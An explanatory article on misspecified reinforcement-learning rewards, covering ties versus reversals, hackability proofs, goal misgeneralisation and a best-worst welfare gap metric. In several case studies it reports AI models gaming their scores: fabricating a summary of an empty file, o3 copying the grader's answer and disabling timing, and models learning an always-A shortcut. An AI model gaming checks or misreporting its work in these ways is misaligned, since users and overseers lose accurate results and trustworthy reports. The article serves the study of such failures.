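# Unintended strategies that earn equal reward under a misspecified objective, and how to measure the welfare they cost

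## Rewards, intended behaviour and ties

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The designer picks the reward to stand for an outcome that people want, and the objective is misspecified where the reward does not match that outcome. Often several behaviours then earn the same reward, although the designer wanted only some of them. The harm such an objective permits depends on how much worse the outcome is under the worst of these behaviours than under the best. Researchers can compute that difference in small problems and estimate it in large ones.

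### Basic terms

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines by five parts. A household robot gives an everyday version of each:

- States are the situations that can arise, such as "robot in the hall, kitchen dirty".
- Actions are what the agent can do, such as moving to the next room or scrubbing the floor.
- Transitions give the probability of each next state once the agent has acted. Scrubbing usually leaves the floor clean, but not always.
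- The reward is a number attached to each step, such as 1 point when a room becomes clean.
- The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, possibly at random. For the robot it is a cleaning routine. The return of a policy is the total discounted reward it collects on average:

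J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over all random outcomes. With γ = 0.9, a routine that earns 1 point at each of the first three steps and nothing afterwards has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Some authors use "return" only for a single run and call the average the policy's value.

The same terms apply to language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the state as the text so far, the action as the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward as typically one score for the finished response. The policy is the model itself, which chooses each token based on the text so far.

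The proxy reward is the objective the designer uses to train or score the system. True welfare is the value of the outcome to the designer, or to the people the system serves. The two can coincide in chess. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, observes that, ignoring draws, a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position captures what a player wants. In most tasks, designers cannot specify what they want so completely, so they use something they can measure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models from people's judgements of their answers, describes the reward signal in that method as "at best a proxy objective".

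### The cleaning robot

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is the set of rooms the robot cleans, so there are eight policies, and the return is the undiscounted sum of the rewards for those rooms. True welfare is 1 for each clean room, but the designer rewards only some of the rooms. One proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. A narrower proxy gives 1 point for the attic only.

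| Rooms cleaned | True welfare | Proxy for attic and bedroom | Proxy for attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Cleaning tasks remain a common test bed. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses one with a deliberate mismatch between the proxy and true objectives, which lets the experimenters measure exactly how much a remedy helps.

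### Reversals and ties

The attic-only proxy gives 1 point for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. But cleaning the attic is worth 1 to the household, while cleaning the other two rooms is worth 2 in total. This is a reversal, because the proxy ranks the worse behaviour above the better one.

Under the proxy for attic and bedroom, cleaning only those two rooms earns 2 points, and so does cleaning all three. This is a tie between a good and a bad behaviour, so something other than the objective determines which one appears.

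A proxy can have ties even if it has no reversals. Among the eight policies, the proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom never ranks a worse set of rooms strictly above a better one, so Skalse and colleagues call it unhackable. But a robot that cleans the attic and bedroom and never enters the kitchen earns the same proxy reward as one that cleans all three rooms.

The attic-only proxy has both faults, and which one matters depends on what the robot can do. All four policies that include the attic earn the maximum of 1 point, so a robot with time to clean all three rooms may end up cleaning anywhere from one to three. The reversal doesn't affect this outcome, because skipping the attic never earns the top score. Now suppose that the attic takes as long as the other two rooms together, and the robot has time for only one of these jobs. Cleaning the attic earns 1 point and cleaning the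 other two rooms earns 0, so any training method that works will steer the robot to the job worth less.

A stronger optimiser makes a reversal more dangerous because it finds the top-scoring behaviour more reliably. In a tie, extra optimisation changes nothing once the agent has reached the top score.

Reversals can be severe even when the designer's mistake looks small. Van Roy gives an example with three states. The agent waits for a long time in a common state with a reward of 0, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1 to a goal with a large reward M, and then goes back to waiting. It can also choose to stay in the intermediate state. A designer who sees that this state leads to the goal might give it a modest positive reward, say M/20. If M is 1,000 and the average wait is 100 steps, a full circuit takes about 102 steps and earns 999 of true reward, or nearly 10 a step.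 Under the proxy, the circuit also earns about 10 a step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 50 a step. The policy that maximises the proxy therefore stays there permanently, and its true reward is −1 a step, the lowest any policy can get.

When strategies earn equal reward, the agent's starting point can matter a great deal. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses a model that begins training with a poor output more probable than the best one. If the proxy scores the poor output above the model's current average, progress can stall near that output, even though the proxy ranks the best output higher. Initial habits that can hold training back even when the proxy ranks outputs correctly have still more influence when it scores them equally.

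Small changes to the objective can also break a tie. If the designer of the attic-and-bedroom proxy subtracts 0.1 points per room for battery use, cleaning two rooms earns 1.8 and cleaning three earns 1.7, so the tie becomes a reversal. Discounting can have a similar effect. With γ = 0.9 and one room per step, a robot that starts with the kitchen collects 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 points, while one that goes straight to the attic and bedroom collects 1.9. Exact ties are therefore too narrow a category for most practical work. It is more useful to count behaviours as equivalent when their returns lie within a stated slack, ε (epsilon), of the highest proxy return.

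### An old case and a recent one

The best-known older case is a boat-racing agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent learned to play CoastRunners, a video game in which most players take the goal to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the others. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Completing the course normally could not match that score, so this was a reversal rather than a tie, and no tie-breaking method would have made the agent finish the race.

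The scoring and the course together caused the fault. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) say the agent probably would not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been placed slightly differently or the track had no lagoon. We therefore cannot tell from a reward alone whether it contains a reversal.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, asked language models to summarise three articles and save the summaries in a results file. One article file was empty. A short scoring script, which the models could read, returned 1 if the results file held exactly three entries, each with the right file name and an answer of 200 to 500 characters, and 0 otherwise. The script did not check the content of the answers, so any answers that met these requirements tied.

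An invented summary of the missing article therefore earns 1. A note of the same length reporting that the file was empty also earns 1, so the two tie exactly, although the experimenters counted only the invention as gaming. Leaving the entry out is also honest but earns 0, so invention scores higher than omission, which is a reversal. The same scoring rule can thus produce a tie or a reversal, depending on which honest alternative the invention is compared with.

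In one transcript, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the script and made up a summary in the required format. The experimenters also tried adding an instruction to leave out the entry for any impossible task. With this instruction, the rate of gaming in this test was below 3 percent for every model except xAI's Grok, for which it fell to 7 percent. Under the published script, a model that leaves out an entry loses the full point, so the low rates are due to the wording of the request, not the score.

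Clear reversals still occur. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program looked up the answer already computed by the scoring code, and it disabled the step needed for accurate timing. It appeared to run almost infinitely fast, which no honest solution could match. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. Ignorance of the designer's intent could explain the behaviour of the boat agent, which had no general knowledge of what a race is for, but it does not explain o3's behaviour.

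### What authors mean by reward hacking

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which was easier. If the blocks were equally tall, flipping raised the face about as high as stacking would have, so the two strategies nearly tied in reward.

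Skalse and colleagues use "reward hacking" for when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Their definition includes reward tampering, where an agent corrupts the process that generates its reward, for example by interfering with a sensor. Their paper also circulates under the title *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.

Many authors, including Dharna and colleagues, treat "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" as synonyms. Others use the terms less consistently. For example, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) introduces specification gaming as another name for reward hacking, then lists it as one of six kinds of reward hacking.

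A more consequential disagreement is whether reward hacking must arise from training. In the narrow usage, it happens only when training reinforces an unintended behaviour because the reward function scored it highly. The broad usage covers any cheating on a task, including by a finished model that no longer receives rewards. METR adopts the broad usage, while noting that its evaluations give the model no reward. The post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* proposes calling the training problem "misspecified-reward exploitation" and cheating on a task stated in the prompt "task gaming". Either can occur without the other. A model may learn to flatter people because a reward function favours flattery, with no task to cheat on, and a model may cheat on tests although training never rewarded it for cheating. The distinction matters because fixing the training reward may not stop cheating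 that has another cause.

For comparing objectives, it is enough to define reward hacking, or specification gaming, broadly as scoring well on the proxy reward through behaviour the designer did not intend. This definition is close to the test that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues apply, and it covers ties. The formal definition of a hackable pair of rewards excludes ties, such as the robot that skips the kitchen, because it requires the proxy and the true reward to rank two policies in strictly opposite orders. Hackability also does not measure harm. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, knowing that a pair is hackable is not enough to determine whether the policy that training produces is beneficial or detrimental.

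### The order of work

The first step in judging how well an objective constrains behaviour is to find the ties, which are the behaviours whose proxy return is within the slack of the highest. The gap, in its simplest form, is the true welfare of the best of these behaviours minus that of the worst. In a problem as small as the cleaning robot, one can compute the gap by listing every policy, but larger problems call for a bound. The next step is to measure trained systems, because the gap describes what an objective permits, and training may favour some tied behaviours over others. The last step is to change the objective to narrow the gap, and then to measure again.

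## How an objective comes to score unintended behaviour equally

Finding out why an objective produces a tie starts with two behaviours that earn the same proxy return, one the designer wants and one the designer does not. The checks below point to four possible causes, and a tie can have more than one.

| Check on the two behaviours | Cause, if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does the return stay the same however far the feature that distinguishes them varies? | The reward leaves that feature out |
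| Does the return change only when that feature crosses a threshold? | The score is coarse, or pass/fail |
| Would every reward that scores the acceptable behaviours equally give the unwanted one the same score? | The form of the reward forces the tie |
| Do they differ only in situations that never come up in training? | The training situations are too narrow |

### A feature left out of the reward

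The cleaning robot's reward can be written as three numbers, for the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. True welfare is [1, 1, 1], and the proxy that leaves out the kitchen is [1, 1, 0]. To judge such omissions, Skalse and colleagues compare how two rewards order the same set of policies. Rewards R₁ and R₂ form a hackable pair on that set if it contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

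where J₁ and J₂ are the returns under the two rewards. If the set contains no such policies, the pair is unhackable.

A stricter relation is simplification. R₂ is a simplification of R₁ if it merges some of the distinctions that R₁ makes and changes nothing else. This takes three conditions:

- Whenever J₁(π) < J₁(π′), J₂(π) ≤ J₂(π′).
- Whenever J₁(π) = J₁(π′), J₂(π) = J₂(π′).
- At least one pair of policies has equal returns under R₂ and different returns under R₁.

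Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 2 and 4 to the household. The eight policies then have eight different true returns, from 0 to 7. The proxy [0, 2, 4], which leaves out the attic, is a simplification because each policy ties with the one that differs from it only in the attic, and no ranking reverses.

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is not a simplification of [1, 1, 1], although the pair is unhackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning only the attic and 0 for cleaning only the kitchen, which are equally good for the household. Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that omissions are safe if the omitted details together matter less than any single detail that remains. Leaving out the kitchen is a borderline case, because its value of 1 equals the value of each remaining room. Leaving out both the bedroom and the kitchen omits a total value of 2, which is more than the attic's 1, so the attic-only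 proxy has a reversal. Omissions can do more harm when the omitted feature competes with the rewarded ones for a shared resource such as time or money.

These results assume that the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. If it can also act at random, the proxy [1, 1, 0] becomes hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1 under the proxy and is worth 1 to the household. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten earns only 0.9 under the proxy but is worth 1.9. With fixed sets of rooms, a lower proxy score means the robot cleans at least one fewer rewarded room, and cleaning the kitchen can at most make up for that loss. With randomness, the proxy score can fall by just 0.1 while cleaning the kitchen adds 1 to the robot's worth to the household.

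The general reason is that return is linear in a policy's occupancy measure, which is how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state and takes each action there. If a robot scrubs the kitchen at the first and third steps and γ = 0.9, the occupancy of that state and action is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. Writing F(s, a) for the occupancy of action a in state s, the return is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

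with the sum running over all states and actions.

Each policy is therefore a point in a space with one axis for each combination of state and action. A reward is a direction in that space. Moving in that direction raises the return, and moving at right angles to it leaves the return unchanged. If two rewards point in different directions, some moves raise one return and lower the other. When the available policies fill a region of the space, a small enough move of this kind from inside the region leads to another available policy, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

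Skalse and colleagues prove that the set of all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose actions at random, fills such a region. On that set, a pair of rewards can be unhackable only if one reward is constant, giving every policy the same return, or if both rewards rank all policies in the same order. A proxy that ranks policies in the same order as the true reward simplifies nothing, so the only real simplification is a constant reward.

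The problem remains even among policies that score well, because the same theorem covers the set of all policies whose proxy return is within any positive slack of the best. For example, a robot that cleans the attic and bedroom has a proxy return of 2 and a true return of 2. One that always cleans the bedroom and kitchen and cleans the attic 19 times in 20 has a proxy return of 1.95 and a true return of 2.95. With a slack of 0.1, both count as equivalent to the best, and the proxy ranks the first slightly higher even though its true return is lower.

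Finite sets of policies are different because there can be gaps between the policies. Skalse and colleagues show that if at least two policies in the set have different occupancy measures, every reward has an unhackable partner that is not constant and orders the policies differently. Their proof gradually changes a reward into its own negative. Some pair of policies must switch order along the way, and because returns change smoothly, the two must tie before they switch. The partner is the reward at the first point where the ordering changes.

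Lowering the robot's reward for cleaning the kitchen produces a tie just before it produces a reversal. As the reward falls from 1 towards 0, no ranking among the eight policies reverses. At 0, cleaning the kitchen makes no difference to the score, so the proxy [1, 1, 0] scores cleaning the other two rooms the same as cleaning all three. This is the last unhackable proxy as the reward falls, because below 0 the proxy ranks cleaning those two rooms above cleaning all three.

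More generally, if a pair of reward functions is unhackable but the two functions order policies differently, there must be two policies that one function scores equally and the other does not. When the proxy is the one that scores them equally, the agent may follow the worse policy without lowering its score, like the robot that skips the kitchen.

A constant reward, the extreme case, is unhackable with every other reward because it never ranks one policy above another. It therefore does not constrain the agent at all, and all eight policies tie, with true welfare from 0 to 3. The attic-only proxy is hackable, but it rules out the worst outcome because every top-scoring policy cleans at least one room. So the fact that a proxy is unhackable is not evidence that it constrains behaviour well.

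Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict in another way, because it counts behaviours with a low proxy return and a high true return even if training would almost never find them. Their example is a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

### A coarse or pass/fail score

A reward may include the right feature but measure it too roughly. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the designer gives 1 point for each room. A robot with time for all three will clean them all. If it has time for only one, the attic and kitchen earn the same reward, although the kitchen is worth twice as much. Skalse and colleagues use these values as an example of an unhackable pair of reward functions. If the kitchen were worth 3, the pair would be hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom would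 earn more points than cleaning the kitchen alone (2 versus 1) but be worth less (2.5 versus 3).

Varying one feature over its whole range, with everything else fixed, shows whether a score is coarse about that feature or omits it. Under [1, 1, 0], nothing the robot does in the kitchen changes the return. Under a pass/fail score for a clean kitchen, the return changes only when the kitchen crosses the pass mark. The script that accepted any summary of 200 to 500 characters was coarse about length and omitted accuracy. A program's test suite is also a coarse score if it reports only whether the program passed.

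Suppose people would rate summaries from 0 to 10, and the reward is 1 for a rating of at least 5 and 0 otherwise. A single summary never earns less reward than a worse one, but all summaries rated 5 to 10 earn the same reward.

Random behaviour adds reversals here too. A model that always writes summaries rated 5 earns 1. A model whose summaries are rated 10 nine times in ten and 4 otherwise has an average rating of 9.4 but earns only 0.9. Skalse and colleagues give a similar example with an agent moving along a line, where the true reward is a bell curve over positions and the proxy is a step function. Moving at random from one position to either of two others has a higher true return than staying, but a lower proxy return. Rounding a reward therefore does not always simplify it in their sense.

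### A tie forced by the form of the reward

Some ties remain whatever numbers the designer chooses. The rewards considered so far are Markov rewards, which depend on the present state and action and not on what happened earlier. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied which tasks such rewards can express. One way to define a task is to list a set of acceptable policies and treat all the others as bad. A reward can then express the task by either of two criteria:

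- Under the equal criterion, all acceptable policies earn the same return, which is the highest possible, and every bad policy earns less.
- Under the range criterion, every acceptable policy earns more than every bad one, but the acceptable ones may earn different amounts.

In Proposition 3.1, Abel and colleagues state that some sets of policies meet the range criterion but cannot meet the equal criterion. Their example has two states and two actions, so there are four deterministic policies, three acceptable and one bad. Suppose, for instance, that a robot cleans a bathroom and then a kitchen, using soap or bleach in each. The household can tolerate the fumes from one bleached room but not from two, so bleaching both is the bad policy. The household has no preference among the other three.

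The equal criterion fails in three steps:

1. Soap in both rooms must earn the same as bleach in the bathroom and soap in the kitchen. These routines differ only in the bathroom, so soap and bleach must earn the same there.
2. Soap in both rooms must also earn the same as soap in the bathroom and bleach in the kitchen. So soap and bleach must earn the same in the kitchen.
3. Bleach in both rooms therefore earns the same as soap in both, which is the highest return.

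Discounting doesn't help, because it multiplies everything earned in the kitchen by the same factor. The state records which room the robot is in but not what it used in the last room. If the state included both, the reward could penalize the second use of bleach. Abel and colleagues leave out rewards that depend on the whole history, partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length.

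A small penalty can satisfy the range criterion. If soap earns 1 in each room and bleach earns 0.9, the undiscounted returns are as follows.

| Bathroom | Kitchen | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soap | Soap | Yes | 2.0 |
| Soap | Bleach | Yes | 1.9 |
| Bleach | Soap | Yes | 1.9 |
| Bleach | Bleach | No | 1.8 |

A slack of 0.1 includes the three acceptable routines and excludes the bad one, but a slack of 0.2 includes all four. This solution therefore works only if training reliably gets within less than 0.2 of the best return. It also steers the robot towards soap, although the household did not mind which it used.

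In other cases neither criterion can be met. Suppose the household wants bleach in exactly one room. The returns of the two acceptable routines add up to the value of soaping and bleaching each room once, and so do the returns of the two bad routines. Because the totals are equal, the acceptable routines cannot both earn more than the bad ones. Abel and colleagues use a set with the same structure to show that making the two acceptable policies optimal also makes the two bad ones optimal.

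A designer can check for this kind of tie by combining acceptable policies. If several policies are optimal, so is any hybrid that, in each state, follows one of the policies that visit that state. If any such hybrid of acceptable policies is unacceptable, no Markov reward will meet the equal criterion. In an example from Abel and colleagues, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any direction will do. A hybrid of "always left" and "always up" is unacceptable because it changes direction from square to square.

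For small problems, they also provide an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It computes the occupancy measures of the acceptable policies and of every policy that differs from one of them by a single action. It then uses linear programming to look for rewards that score the acceptable policies equally and the others lower by as wide a margin as possible. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. But if the reward can take only finitely many values, as a pass/fail score does, a variant of the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

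Forced ties are common in small random problems. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, typically in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward. More sets could meet the range criterion than the equal criterion, and fewer could meet the equal criterion when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. These proportions may not hold for real tasks, where designers don't choose acceptable behaviours at random.

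Using several rewards, each with a minimum, can avoid a forced tie. The household could count uses of bleach and require at least one and at most one. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that such rewards can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from any set of bad ones, provided that no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as a bad one. The number of rewards needed never exceeds the number of bad policies. A single reward with one minimum is enough only if no random mixture of acceptable policies has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of bad ones. This condition fails when exactly one room needs bleach, because an even mixture of the two acceptable routines uses bleach in each room half the time, and so does an even mixture of the two bad ones.

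Miura's condition excludes another case that Abel and colleagues describe, in which two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can distinguish these policies, but this doesn't matter in that environment because they behave identically. It may matter if the environment changes and the agent does reach that state.

### Behaviours that match only in training

Even a correct reward can score intended and unintended behaviour equally if the training situations are too narrow. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so heading for the coin and heading right earned the same reward. When the researchers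 moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, contrast it with specification gaming, in which the reward itself is wrong. In CoinRun the reward was correct, but the training levels were poorly chosen. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines the tie formally. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies under every condition that occurs in training.

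Training can produce an unintended strategy even when its reward doesn't exactly match that of the intended one. Shah and colleagues describe a game in which an agent gains points for apples and loses them when monsters catch it. Shields protect the agent but earn no points. An agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone. Its training contained evidence that only apples earned points, but an agent that always preferred shields still did well in training. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed the problem.

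An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert bot. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a bot that visited them in the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points, whereas doing nothing or acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

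Two trained policies can also behave identically throughout training and still differ internally. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) tested what happens to such policies when the task changes, in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. In statistics, the Rashomon effect is the finding that many models can fit the same data equally well while relying on different features. For sequential decisions, they define it as policies that learn from the same data and behave identically, but differ internally by some chosen measure. They measured how strongly each input, such as the fuel level or the taxi's position, influenced the choice of action.

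The task was to drive a taxi and complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The experimenters computed an optimal policy and trained 100 neural networks to imitate it, each from a different random starting point. This training used no reward, so the experiment is about matching behaviours rather than an agent exploiting a score. The experimenters then calculated every state each network could reach and the probability of every move, so they could compare the networks exactly instead of estimating from test drives. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically and completed all five jobs with probability 1.

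Gross and colleagues gave more jobs to five policies that behaved identically but differed internally. The table shows the probability of completing all the jobs.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.0 |

At seven jobs, the five policies ranged from always failing to always succeeding, and none could complete nine. No amount of testing on five jobs could have shown which policy to choose. A majority vote among the five policies always completed seven jobs but never eight. The experiment is small and does not show goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense, because the failing taxis may have been incompetent. One of the inputs was the number of jobs done, which in the longer task exceeded the values the networks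 had learned from.

Language models provide a more direct test. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics problems and rewarded correct answers. In one version of the training set, the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate, but always choosing A earned the same reward as solving the problems.

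The experimenters then tested the models on 135 new problems with the answers shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, scored about 67 percent after training on shuffled answers. After training with the correct answer always at A, it scored about 26 percent, close to chance, and chose A 99 percent of the time. Some larger Qwen2.5 models trained on the same biased set stayed accurate and rarely used the shortcut, though the objective allowed either solving the problems or always choosing A.

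Some models could still do the mathematics after biased training. Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong option in about 66 percent of the test problems even though its written reasoning supported the correct answer, as judged by a second language model. A simpler check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, put this figure at 19 percent. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but after ordinary training the two measures fell to 6 percent and 0.

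The habit also extended beyond mathematics. On 50 questions from other subjects, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77 percent of the time after biased training, compared with 27 percent after ordinary training. After 200 more training steps with shuffled answers, two of the biased Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84 percent of these questions, so breaking a tie late in training does not always undo the habit learned earlier.

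In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small Gemma model to answer as either of two characters, so that later training would favour a narrow behaviour. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, and the model came to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on questions labelled A and fell from 40 percent to 0 on the same questions labelled B. A character who answered equally well under both labels would have earned as much reward as Alice, but the model had learned no such character. Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is artificial, but it shows that when behaviours earn equal reward, which one training favours depends on the behaviours a model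 already has.

They also analyse what happens when a model does have several behaviours that tie for the highest reward. In their simplified account, the model is a mixture of fixed policies, and training changes only the weight on each. The logarithm of a policy's weight, apart from a term common to all policies, grows at the rate

weight × (policy's reward − average reward)

Suppose two policies each earn a reward of 1 and have weights of 0.3 and 0.1, while a third earns 0 and has a weight of 0.6. The average reward is 0.4, so the weights of the two tied policies grow at rates of 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18 and 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.06. The gap between them widens even though they earn the same reward. Training a real network also changes the policies themselves, so this result shows a tendency and does not predict the outcome of a given training run.

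Earlier training can supply that head start. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, most of them in two stages with different goals. Each agent then chose between pairs of objects, many of which it had never seen. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that no longer earned reward. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for it grew stronger and kept the agent from learning to value the new feature.

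Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in their own maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Since two such similar experiments gave opposite results, a designer who needs to know which of two equally rewarded goals an agent has learned should test it in a situation where the goals lead to different actions.

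## Defining and computing the gap for one agent

The attic-only proxy constrains the cleaning robot less than the proxy for attic and bedroom, because the robot can skip two rooms instead of one without losing points. The same comparison for any objective takes two numbers for every policy π: its proxy return, J_proxy(π), and its true welfare, J_true(π). Let M be the highest proxy return that any policy can earn. The reward-equivalent policies at slack ε are those with

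J_proxy(π) ≥ M − ε

Three levels of true welfare then describe the objective:

- V is the highest true welfare that any policy can reach.
- B(ε) is the highest true welfare among the reward-equivalent policies.
- W(ε) is the lowest true welfare among the reward-equivalent policies.

The best-worst gap is B(ε) − W(ε). The total loss is V − W(ε), and it has two parts:

V − W(ε) = [V − B(ε)] + [B(ε) − W(ε)]

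The unrecoverable loss, V − B(ε), is the part that remains even if the agent always picks the best of the policies that its objective scores equally. The rest is the best-worst gap, which the agent avoids if it happens to pick the best one.

Most of these pieces come from published work. In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) define B and W for exact ties and call them the optimistic and pessimistic values. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) take the worst case over all responses within a slack of the best. A closely related paper in supervised learning, *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), measures the range of disparities over all models that perform about as well as a benchmark. "Best-worst gap" and "total loss" are not standard names, and both quantities, like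 the two-part split, combine the published ones.

### The cleaning robot

True welfare is again 1 for each clean room, so V = 3. The table lists each proxy's rewards in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

| Proxy | Slack | Best | Worst | Unrecoverable loss | Best-worst gap | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 0] | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| [1, 0, 0] | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| [1, 1, −1] | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
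| [1, 1, 0.01] | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [1, 1, 0.01] | 0.01 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The proxies [1, 1, 0] and [1, 1, −1] have the same total loss for different reasons. Under [1, 1, 0], the household loses nothing if the robot is in the habit of cleaning kitchens. Under [1, 1, −1], which penalises cleaning the kitchen, only one policy earns the top score of 2, so the gap is 0. But that policy leaves the kitchen dirty, and the household still loses 1. A gap of 0 means that the objective determines how much welfare people get, and that amount may be low.

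The proxy [1, 1, 0.01] has no tie for the highest return. Cleaning all three rooms earns 2.01 and skipping the kitchen earns 2, so the objective looks perfect at zero slack. But the difference is only half a percent of the return, and few training methods reliably get that close to the optimum. With a slack of 0.01, the worst value drops from 3 to 2, the same as if the designer had left the kitchen out of the proxy.

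The split also depends on the environment. If the robot has time only for the attic or for the other two rooms, under the attic-only proxy it chooses the attic, worth 1, over the other two rooms, worth 2 together. Compared with the case where it has time for all three rooms, the gap falls from 2 to 0 and the unrecoverable loss rises from 0 to 1.

### Ties broken for or against the designer

Game theorists study this problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower sees it and responds. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes training from human feedback as such a game. The leader is the designer, who chooses the reward model and the penalty for departing from the original model, and the follower is the process that optimises the policy.

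If several responses are equally good for the follower, the leader's payoff depends on which one the follower picks. *Introduction to Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints (MPECs) and Bilevel Optimization* (2026) sets out the two usual assumptions. In the strong, or optimistic, version, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. In the weak, or pessimistic, version, it breaks them against the leader. A designer choosing a reward R therefore solves one of two problems:

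- Strong: maximise over R the highest J_true(π) among the policies that are optimal for R.
- Weak: maximise over R the lowest J_true(π) among the policies that are optimal for R.

For a reward that the designer has already chosen, these highest and lowest values are B(0) and W(0).

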